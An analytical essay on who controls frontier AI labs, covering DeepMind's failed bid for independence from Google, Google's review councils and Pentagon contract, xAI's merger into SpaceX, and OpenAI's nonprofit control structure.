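DeepMind Health shows how quickly an applied arm could lose its separate identity within Google. The unit, led by Suleyman, made an app that alerted hospital staff to patients who were getting worse. Google announced its own health division on 8 November 2018 and said five days later that DeepMind Health would join it. DeepMind's partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The hospitals' contracts therefore gave them some protection, but DeepMind apparently had no protection against losing the unit.

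### A company without shareholders

The most ambitious proposal was the global interest company, which was DeepMind's own term and not a category in British law. It would have had no shareholders and existed to serve the public. The closest existing form is a company limited by guarantee, whose members have votes but no stake they can sell. Google would have licensed technology from DeepMind instead of owning the company.

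Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that describes a very similar idea. Unnamed people familiar with the plans told the newspaper that DeepMind's founders wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single corporate entity should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

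A company without shareholders avoids most of the problems in the table above. Section 168 would still let the members vote to remove directors, but Google need not be a member. The directors could also put the public first without having to justify it as good for Alphabet, because they would have a duty to pursue the company's stated purpose.

The founders would have given up some security too, since the proposal would have protected DeepMind's research from Google more reliably than it protected their jobs. If the same nine people had been both the directors and the only members, any five could have dismissed another, so three people from Alphabet and two independents could have removed Hassabis.

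Google's influence would have depended on the licence, especially on whether it covered AGI. Under a licence to everything DeepMind ever made, Google could have used an AGI however it liked, and the new company's directors could have done little to stop it. If the licence excluded AGI, or let the directors refuse particular uses, Google would have been paying for research whose most valuable result it might never receive. No known term of the proposal resolves this conflict. OpenAI and Microsoft later had the same disagreement over their licence.

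### The money and the plan to walk away

DeepMind needed a very large source of funds to survive. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* puts its losses at £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, when it spent £398 million on staff. It also had more than £1 billion of debt due within the year, most of it owed to Alphabet.

The founders planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors in case Google refused. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting, to pledge $1 billion of it. The money could have funded DeepMind if Google agreed to release it, or a new laboratory if the founders resigned and took their researchers with them. The second option gave the founders a way to threaten Google.

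In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told the staff about the planned separation. The announcement was risky because they had no signed contract. It made refusing harder for Google, since hundreds of researchers now expected independence and some would be angry not to get it. But it also tied the founders' reputations to a result they could not achieve alone.

A new term sheet in 2018 set Google's support at $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year. If both sides had carried it out, Google would have more than doubled the budget of a laboratory it no longer controlled. DeepMind's 2018 costs, calculated by adding its revenue to its loss, were about £573 million, or roughly $700 million.

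The money might not have lasted long. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) gives administrative expenses of £1,254 million for 2021, or about $1.7 billion, which is already above the average in the term sheet. The $5 billion from outside investors would have covered seven years at the 2018 rate but less than three at the 2021 rate. These comparisons are rough, because an independent DeepMind would have spent differently and might have paid more for computing. They still suggest that either sum would have funded independence for a limited period, after which DeepMind would have had to return to Google or turn to another company of similar size.

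### What could DeepMind credibly threaten?

The founders' main threat was to leave and take the staff with them. In 2019 Hodson reported that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and he thought this loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power. Google had strong reason to keep those people from joining Facebook or Apple. AI researchers were scarce, and much of the field's best work was published, so a new laboratory could have started from public papers and what its staff remembered.

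But the founders would have had to leave behind DeepMind's code, trained models and patents, which Google owned through the company. The review agreement reportedly stopped Google from taking DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, but nothing suggests that it let the founders take that property with them. They would also have lost access to Google's computers. Training AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, had required enormous amounts of computing.

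Employment terms also made leaving harder. Researchers had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and Hodson's sources insisted on anonymity. The founders were approaching the date when they could leave with all the money due to them from the 2014 sale, and Hodson estimated that Hassabis's shares were worth about £100 million. A source close to the company told him that Alphabet had pushed this date back by two years. If so, Alphabet had made it costly for the founders to leave just as they were trying to use that possibility as leverage. Hodson doubted that money would decide the matter for Hassabis, who seemed to care about it mainly as a means to his research. It may well have mattered more to the colleagues he would have needed to bring along.

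According to DeepMind's 2022 accounts, other Alphabet companies directly employed its workforce. If this was already so during the talks, making the company DeepMind Technologies independent would not have been enough, because those companies would still have employed its researchers.

The threat of a mass resignation was real, but carrying it out would have hurt DeepMind's founders too. Anthropic's history suggests that leaving could have worked. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 without OpenAI's models and built a leading laboratory within a few years. But they funded it partly with billions of dollars from Google and Amazon, and DeepMind's founders were trying to escape that kind of dependence. DeepMind's founders also wanted to keep the organisation they had spent years building, which a mass resignation would have broken up.

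Delay helped Google. Researchers had a reason to stay as long as the talks continued, and every year DeepMind cost more to run and became harder for an outside investor to fund. There is no evidence that Google dragged out the negotiation on purpose, but it had little reason to hurry, since the existing arrangement gave it most of what it wanted.

DeepMind's position also depended heavily on Page. He and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, held a majority of the votes at Alphabet, so he could approve an unusual deal. In December 2019 Page stepped down, and Pichai, who had objected to the separation, became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. Suleyman, who had helped to recruit Hoffman, moved from DeepMind to Google at about the same time.

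### Google's case for saying no

Google had good reasons to refuse. It had covered DeepMind's losses since the purchase, and Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reports that Google's Irish unit waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan to the laboratory. Google told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense after it had spent so much. On its own this is a weak argument, because that money was gone whether or not Google agreed. A better argument is that Alphabet's directors have duties to its shareholders, and they would have had to explain why the company should promise $15 billion to a laboratory while giving up ownership of what might be the most valuable technology in its history.

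The founders' strongest reply was that Google would have a licence and would not lose its investment. But a licence from a company with its own board is worth less than ownership, especially if the board can refuse permission. Pichai also had to worry that, if Google's products came to depend on DeepMind's research, a disagreement among nine directors could delay a product while a rival released its own.

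Google also doubted the incentives of independent directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace directors who make expensive mistakes. DeepMind's independent directors would have had no money at stake. If they had blocked a safe and useful product, Google would have borne the cost, while the directors might have been praised for their caution. Giving them Alphabet shares would have tied them to Google's profits, which would have defeated the purpose of appointing them.

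DeepMind's own experience supported Google's doubts. The outsiders on its first ethics board had included Musk, who helped found a competitor, OpenAI, within months. Hoffman also put money into OpenAI at its launch, and in 2017 he joined the board of Microsoft, one of Google's largest rivals. He may have sincerely believed that nobody should control AGI alone, and funding several laboratories is consistent with that view. But from Google's perspective, he was offering $1 billion to take DeepMind out of the group while holding interests in two of its competitors.

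DeepMind's leaders also did not always want strong outsiders supervising them. Mike Bracken sat on the unpaid panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work. Several people familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken asked Suleyman to give panel members the powers of non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed. Bracken quit in December 2017, six months after staff heard about the plan for DeepMind's independence. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of the incident, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak in public made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged.

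These objections count against particular independent directors, or against giving them broad powers, but they are less convincing as a defence of Google's sole control. Google's executives had their own incentives, which were to release products and earn money from them. The founders had wanted to guard against this danger since 2013. The companies could have excluded people with ties to competitors, set fixed terms and limited the independents' vote to a short list of decisions about AGI. Such a narrow veto would have constrained Google little in ordinary years, and may have been a more realistic request than a company without shareholders.

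### The refusal

Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Wall Street Journal reported the news on 21 May, again from unnamed sources. In its reply to The Verge, DeepMind said it had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support" and did not dispute that the talks had failed.

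Hassabis stayed after Google refused, whatever he had told the company he might do, and no large part of the staff left to start a new laboratory, so Google had judged the threat correctly.

Alphabet was willing to create separate companies when less was at stake. Later in 2021 it spun Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery business, out of DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. He moved from running Google DeepMind to chairing it in August 2026, but he still leads Isomorphic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Isomorphic has its own identity and management, much as Nest and Calico did in 2015, but it does not give outsiders control over AGI.

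DeepMind Technologies remained a subsidiary with a conventional board. Its 2022 accounts list three directors, none of them a founder, with no more than two serving at a time. All of its £1,081 million in revenue came from research for other companies in the group, at a price set at its costs plus a margin. The profits it now reported therefore resulted from the group's internal pricing. The directors could treat the company as solvent because Google had promised in writing to support it for at least another twelve months.

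## What happens when the parent absorbs the developer: Google DeepMind and xAI

Google absorbed DeepMind's health unit first, which made the hospital app Streams. By the end of 2017 Mustafa Suleyman had signed agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The work required confidential patient records, and the country's information commissioner found that one partner hospital had broken the law in handling them.

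Suleyman had set up the unit's unpaid Independent Review Panel to reassure people about this. Its members could question staff, commission outside audits and publish what they found. Several people told Hodson that Mike Bracken resigned because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight.

Bracken had asked for directors' powers, which would have given members a vote and the right to see the company's books. Members still could not have stopped the unit's transfer to Google, since Alphabet could dismiss any DeepMind director. But they would probably have heard about the transfer earlier, and could have recorded their objections before Google announced it.

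Julian Huppert defended the panel on the grounds that its members could speak publicly. This defence had some merit, because directors normally have to keep board business confidential. The panel used this freedom in its second annual report, in June 2018, to press DeepMind to explain its business model and its ties to Alphabet. Five months later Google announced it was taking over the unit, and there is no sign that the panel had enough warning to campaign against the move.

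In 2016 Suleyman had promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. Now Streams was to become a Google service. DeepMind replied that the change did not allow other Google products to use the data, a narrower promise than Suleyman's.

The panel closed after DeepMind said that a body designed for a British company was unlikely to suit a global service. Google didn't have to overrule the panel's members, because it moved the work they oversaw into an organisation where they had no role. The hospitals' right to withhold consent to the transfer protected them better than the panel did. Yeovil District Hospital used that right when the transfer took effect in 2019, and its agreement ended.

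### Google's review councils

Google had started to build its own review system in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. The company let the contract lapse, published AI Principles that included a list of uses it would not pursue, and set up internal reviewers. The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives. After the attempt to spin DeepMind out failed in 2021, this council, staffed mostly by Google executives, also became responsible for reviewing DeepMind's work.

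Executives on the council could stop an overeager product team's project, since they ran the divisions involved. But the council was not designed to restrain Google's leadership. These executives all worked for Google, and its chief executive could overrule or replace them.

In March 2019, Google announced a council of outside advisers, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was supposed to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions, but Google would have been free to ignore its advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council before it had met and said it would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

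DeepMind has two internal review bodies. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, co-chair the council. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems.

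| Body | Who chose the members | Who sat on it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Review Panel (2016–2018) | DeepMind | Outside experts | Investigate and criticise publicly |
| External advisory council (2019) | Google | Eight outsiders | Advise, though it never met |
| Advanced Technology Review Council | Google | Mostly Google executives | Approve or stop projects, unless the chief executive overruled it |
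| Responsibility and Safety Council | Apparently DeepMind's management | An internal group with two executives as chairs | Evaluate projects and advise teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Apparently DeepMind's management | An internal group led by Legg | Review protection against extreme risks |

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its written policy on severe risks from advanced models, makes the internal councils somewhat stronger than this suggests. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reaches a listed danger level, DeepMind generally releases it only after a governance body has judged the safety case adequate. The framework lists both DeepMind councils as examples of such bodies, so a careful council could hold up a release. But Google can rewrite the framework, and no outsider has a contractual right to enforce it.

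None of these bodies can bind Google the way the 2014 ethics board reportedly could. They may still prevent a good deal of harm, because most bad decisions in a large company are probably oversights that an informed colleague can catch. But the founders had worried that Google's leaders would want to use a powerful system in a way that DeepMind thought was wrong.

### The merger with Google Brain

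For nine years Google had two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain in its California research division and DeepMind, a separate company in London. TIME recounts that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caught Google unprepared, and that in April 2023 Google merged the two laboratories as Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis ran the new unit. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* pointed out that he would have a larger team and more say over Google's AI policy and strategy.

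The merger gave Hassabis more power within Google but made DeepMind harder to separate from it. During the spin-out talks, both sides could still tell which researchers and programs belonged to DeepMind. After 2023, people from both laboratories worked together on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, which the company put into its search engine and sold to businesses. By August 2026 Hassabis was describing the laboratory to his staff as "the AI engine room of Google".

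This also made the 2014 review agreement harder to apply. The agreement reportedly covered DeepMind's "core AGI technology", but it is unclear whether that would include a system that former Brain employees helped build using methods developed in California. Google could argue that such a system was never DeepMind's. The founders could reply that Google should not be able to escape a contract by mixing the two companies' work. A careful drafter would have covered any successor to DeepMind and any jointly developed technology. Neither company has said whether the agreement did so, or whether it survived the merger.

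### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon contract

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, defended the new version in a post, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

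The change weakened DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council without altering its membership or procedures, which shows that an internal review body is weak if the people it reviews can change the standard it applies. The council judges projects against the AI Principles, so before February 2025 it could have rejected a weapons project by pointing to a written prohibition. Afterwards it had to weigh benefits against risks, and senior managers can more easily argue with that kind of judgment.

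According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), the Pentagon contract of April 2026 lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. This wording leaves the important limits to the government, which makes much of the relevant law and interprets it in secret when the work is classified. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words".

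The contract is hard to reconcile with the ban on military use that the founders obtained in 2014. While the laboratories were separate, Google could have supplied the military with Brain's models and withheld DeepMind's, but Gemini is largely DeepMind's work. The founders may have agreed to give up the ban, it may have had an unpublished expiry date or exception, or Google may have broken it. None of the founders is known to have complained, and their silence was enough to end the ban if nobody besides them and the two companies could enforce it.

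Google had reasons to sign. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would probably have had capable models even if Google had refused. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Given its government business, Google could reasonably fear the same treatment. But a binding restriction is supposed to hold under such pressure, and Google had only a policy, which it had already changed.

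More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to reconsider the contract, but he did not withdraw from it. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June. He said he had argued against the contract internally for months and had tried to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

In 2018, by contrast, employee protests ended Google's involvement in Maven and led to the weapons pledge. Far more people signed that year's petition than the later one. Competitors were also less willing to take Google's place then, and the company was not behind in a race for military and commercial customers.

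DeepMind's researchers still had a great deal of bargaining power in 2026, but they mostly used it for other things. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. Google could respond with retention bonuses. Money is less likely to keep researchers who object to a military contract, but too few left for that reason to change Google's mind.

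### The union

Staff in London then tried a more formal approach, asking Google on 5 May 2026 to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes the CWU as saying that the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. They also wanted a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics oversight body, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. The founders had asked for a similar body thirteen years earlier.

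DeepMind and the unions disagreed from the beginning about how much support the unions had. The unions referred to a vote organised by employees, while DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements can be true if the employees' vote was an informal poll of union supporters.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, a public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this gave the parties 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition. The ballot had not yet taken place on 1 December. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover 1,200 London employees and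 that a simple majority of those voting would be enough.

A recognised union would have an advantage over every council in the table because Google could not close it or remove members from it, so it could keep pressing the same demand for years.

The law would give the union much less power over how Google uses AI. In a statement to AFP, carried in Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, Google described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". British law requires an employer to negotiate on only those three subjects when the committee imposes recognition. Google could therefore lose the ballot and still refuse to discuss an ethics body.

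Even if Google agreed to create one, the unions might not be able to enforce the agreement. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it is in writing and states that it is. The right of moral refusal is the more promising demand, because Google could write it into each employee's contract. Someone disciplined for refusing to work on a targeting system would then have a personal legal claim. Google could still assign the work to somebody else, perhaps in California, so the right would do more to protect employees' consciences than to stop the project, though it might slow the work if enough specialists refused.

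### Hassabis becomes chairman

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis told employees that he was giving up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs. Nobody replaced him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, with responsibility for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff.

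Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The change was probably less abrupt than it looked. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that it didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. His reporting line had also begun to shift in June 2025, when Google made him its chief AI architect. He reported directly to Pichai in that post but still reported to Hassabis as DeepMind's technology chief, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*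 (2025). He stopped reporting to Hassabis in August 2026.

Google's denial may be accurate if research autonomy has its usual meaning, that scientists choose what to study and how. Kavukcuoglu, who has been at DeepMind since its early days, may well protect that freedom, but it does not give the laboratory a say over who uses the results. Google's spokesperson did not claim that Kavukcuoglu could refuse an instruction from Pichai. Hassabis could not have refused one as chief executive either, unless some part of the 2014 agreement was still in force. DeepMind did lose a leader who had his own public standing and sat between its researchers and Google's chief executive.

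Hassabis may have less authority than the title of chair suggests. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and the messages to staff mention no board for him to chair. They describe him as an adviser to Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, and as Pichai's partner on "strategic and global AGI matters". In his message, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". In 2015, when the ethics board met, he had thought it was many decades away. Neither he nor Pichai mentioned an ethics board in their messages, though the earlier one was created for this situation.

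Google also had ordinary business reasons for the reorganisation. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed several release dates, and engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding while Anthropic and OpenAI moved ahead. A chief executive in Pichai's position would want a shorter chain of command whatever he thought about safety. This gives DeepMind's supporters reason to worry, because a subsidiary is most likely to lose independence when its parent is under commercial pressure.

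Jeff Dean left on the same day to start an independent public benefit corporation with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Google will be a founding investor and will supply it with cloud computing. Google was therefore still willing to back an outside research company, as long as it kept the laboratory that makes Gemini.

### Personal influence instead of formal rules

After the spin-out failed, Hassabis came to argue that his own influence inside Google would protect safety better than a governance structure could. His experience gives the argument some force. The ethics board had helped to produce a competitor, and years of negotiation over directors and term sheets had failed. A trusted executive can also intervene in disputes that a contract didn't anticipate, and can do so early, before a product has a launch date and a budget that make it harder to stop.

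The 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain supports Hassabis's position. Because DeepMind had stayed in Google, he gained authority over both laboratories. If it had left, he would have controlled only DeepMind and had little influence over Google Brain. After the merger, DeepMind's safety framework and its AGI Safety Council applied to the models that Google sold, which an independent DeepMind could not have arranged without Google's agreement.

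The end of the weapons pledge is harder to fit into his argument. Hassabis was at the height of his influence in February 2025, when he helped present the change to the public. He may have opposed it privately and lost, in which case his influence was not enough. Or he may have changed his mind about military work, as many people in the industry did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. His influence would then have been enough, but it would have protected only his current beliefs, and the people relying on him would have had no say when those changed. In 2014 he had wanted a rule that would bind Google regardless of what anyone later thought.

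The Pentagon contract raises the same problem. There is no public record of Hassabis trying to stop it. He might have won concessions privately, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. His argument is therefore hard to test fairly, because successful influence often goes unseen while failures get reported. For the same reason, it is a poor basis for public trust, whereas outsiders could, at least in principle, check a published veto by seeing whether anyone uses it.

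The reorganisation in August exposed a more basic weakness, which is that an executive's influence depends on a position the parent company grants and can change, and does not pass automatically to a successor. Hassabis presented the move as his own decision and said it would give him "time and space" to influence what comes next. He may be right, since a chief scientist at Alphabet has access to its most senior people and fewer deadlines. But he no longer manages the people who train Gemini or decide when it is ready, and he has no known right to be consulted if Pichai stops asking for his advice.

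Personal influence and formal rules could also have supported each other. An executive with a veto has a much stronger position in a private argument, even if he never uses the veto. Hassabis did not really choose influence instead of a governance structure, because Google had refused to give him the structure he wanted. His later argument is best read as a defence of making the most of the influence he still had.

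### xAI: from public benefit company to part of SpaceX

Elon Musk, who had tried to block Google's purchase of DeepMind, set up his own developer, xAI, in March 2023. The company, which makes the Grok models, began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to the Delaware public benefit corporation.

State records show that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, a little over a year later. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only when journalists reported on the records in August 2025. Shareholders can vote to end benefit status without the consent of the public it is supposed to serve. The episode suggests that the status is a weak safeguard in a company with a dominant founder, even before the company is acquired.

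In March 2025 xAI merged with X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also controlled. The all-share deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. It gave xAI a stream of posts to train on and a place to distribute Grok. It also put the developer and its largest outlet under one management, so a separate company could no longer refuse to publish Grok's output.

Around the beginning of 2026, users got Grok to generate sexualised pictures of real women, and in some cases children, and post them on X. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in January. The publicly known pressure on xAI came from governments and the press, and there are no reports that its directors intervened.

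SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Any board-level check on Grok now has to come from SpaceX's directors. According to a filing with the US telecommunications regulator before the merger, Musk held about 42 per cent of SpaceX's equity but 79 per cent of its votes. That was enough to elect or remove the entire board by himself, and more than the two-thirds majority that Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, normally requires to change a company's charter.

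SpaceX's directors have legal duties, and they could not ignore minority shareholders when Musk was on both sides of a merger. But those duties mainly protect investors from a bad price. A director who thought SpaceX was releasing a dangerous model would have to persuade Musk or colleagues whom Musk could replace.

This leaves xAI with less internal protection than DeepMind had even after the spin-out failed. At Google, the researchers, the laboratory's leaders and the parent's chief executive were different people with somewhat different aims, so they could at least disagree. At xAI, Musk is the founder, the controlling shareholder and the head of the parent company, so any safeguard against the parent would have to constrain him, and he would have had to create it himself.

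Outside companies can still limit what SpaceX does with AI by refusing to deal with it. In 2026, SpaceX paid $60 billion for the coding assistant Cursor, which relied partly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI then said it would end its supply contract, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. OpenAI said it did not trust SpaceX to keep to the terms, because of alleged past breaches by X and xAI. OpenAI is a competitor and had commercial reasons to leave, so this was hardly a safety measure. But it could act without SpaceX's consent because it owned the models.

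## A nonprofit parent: OpenAI's control structure and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's founders hoped to avoid being owned by a large company, unlike DeepMind's founders, who sold to one and then tried to restrain it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That November, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit. Under its bylaws, nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity unless the board consented.

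A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could buy OpenAI as Google had bought DeepMind. Its directors would choose new directors themselves and owe their duties to its charitable purpose of developing AI that benefits the public. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. He still became co-chair and gave about $38 million.

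Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and a jury sided with the company in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The case made many of the founders' emails, notes and contracts public. This record is detailed but uneven, because each side chose documents that helped it.

### The quarrel over who would control AGI

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that AGI might be possible with less than $10 billion worth of hardware. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Donors were unlikely to pay for that much hardware, and the founders, including Musk, began to discuss a for-profit company.

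Musk wanted to be the company's chief executive and own more than half of it. He proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to 12 or 16 members, he said, so his four seats would make up only a third or a quarter of it.

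The voting rule undermined that promise. Adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, or six votes on a board of seven. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and their majority, for as long as he liked. The same rule would have protected them from removal.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted the proposed structure, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that although he said he did not want such control, he had shown in the negotiation that it mattered a great deal to him. All of them feared that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so Sutskever and Brockman argued that it made no sense to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

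Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual in it. DeepMind's researchers were in the same weak position with Google.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk about control.

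Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He told them to either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

At the trial, Brockman recalled Musk saying that "people needed to know he was in charge" (Dworetzky and Harris, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Altman testified that Musk wanted his control to pass to his children after his death (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Both men were defendants with a strong incentive to make Musk look bad. But the 2017 email was written seven years before the lawsuit, and the terms Musk himself had written down support its objection.

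Brockman's private notes are less flattering to OpenAI. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court ruling from January 2026, quotes him asking himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". OpenAI responds in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. The notes suggest that the people who argued against giving one man control of AGI also hoped to get rich from a for-profit without Musk, though this does not weaken their argument.

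Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### Control without majority ownership

Brockman had reported in January 2018 that the people he was talking to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI registered a limited partnership that September, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), and announced it in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit then moved its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property into the new business but kept the right to control them.

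In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and share the profits but normally have no say in management. OpenAI's nonprofit owned the general partner. The structure later gained another layer, which Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) both describe. By November 2023 it looked like this:

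| Entity | Who had a financial interest | Who controlled it | Its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | Nobody | Its board, which chose its own new members | Oversaw everything below and could dismiss the chief executive |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | Managed the two entities below |
| The holding company | The nonprofit, employees and investors | OpenAI GP LLC | Owned most of the capped-profit company |
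| OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company | The holding company and Microsoft | OpenAI GP LLC | Took Microsoft's investment |

This arrangement separated control from ownership more completely than a special class of shares usually does. Aprill and her co-authors infer from the nonprofit's tax filings that it had no more than half of the financial interest in the capped-profit company. Its control did not depend on that share, because it managed the business through OpenAI GP LLC. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, wrote in a letter to two state attorneys general that a manager has more direct power than a majority shareholder.

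Investors and employees signed documents that began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the company's duty to its mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and that the company might never make a profit. The capped-profit company's agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the partnership, and that only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. ProMarket points out that this test of independence is narrow because it covers only equity. Reid Hoffman, who was also a director of Microsoft, sat on the board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was an investor in the partnership. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether a foundation's stake counted.

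The one real power Microsoft got when it invested $1 billion in July 2019 was a veto over major decisions. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, describes an internal OpenAI memo under which "Major Decisions" needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the money. These decisions included mergers, payouts to partners and changes to the company's structure. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so none of them could go ahead without its approval. It had the same power over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. It could not appoint a director or choose the chief executive.

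### What the profit cap limited

OpenAI capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore keep up to $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

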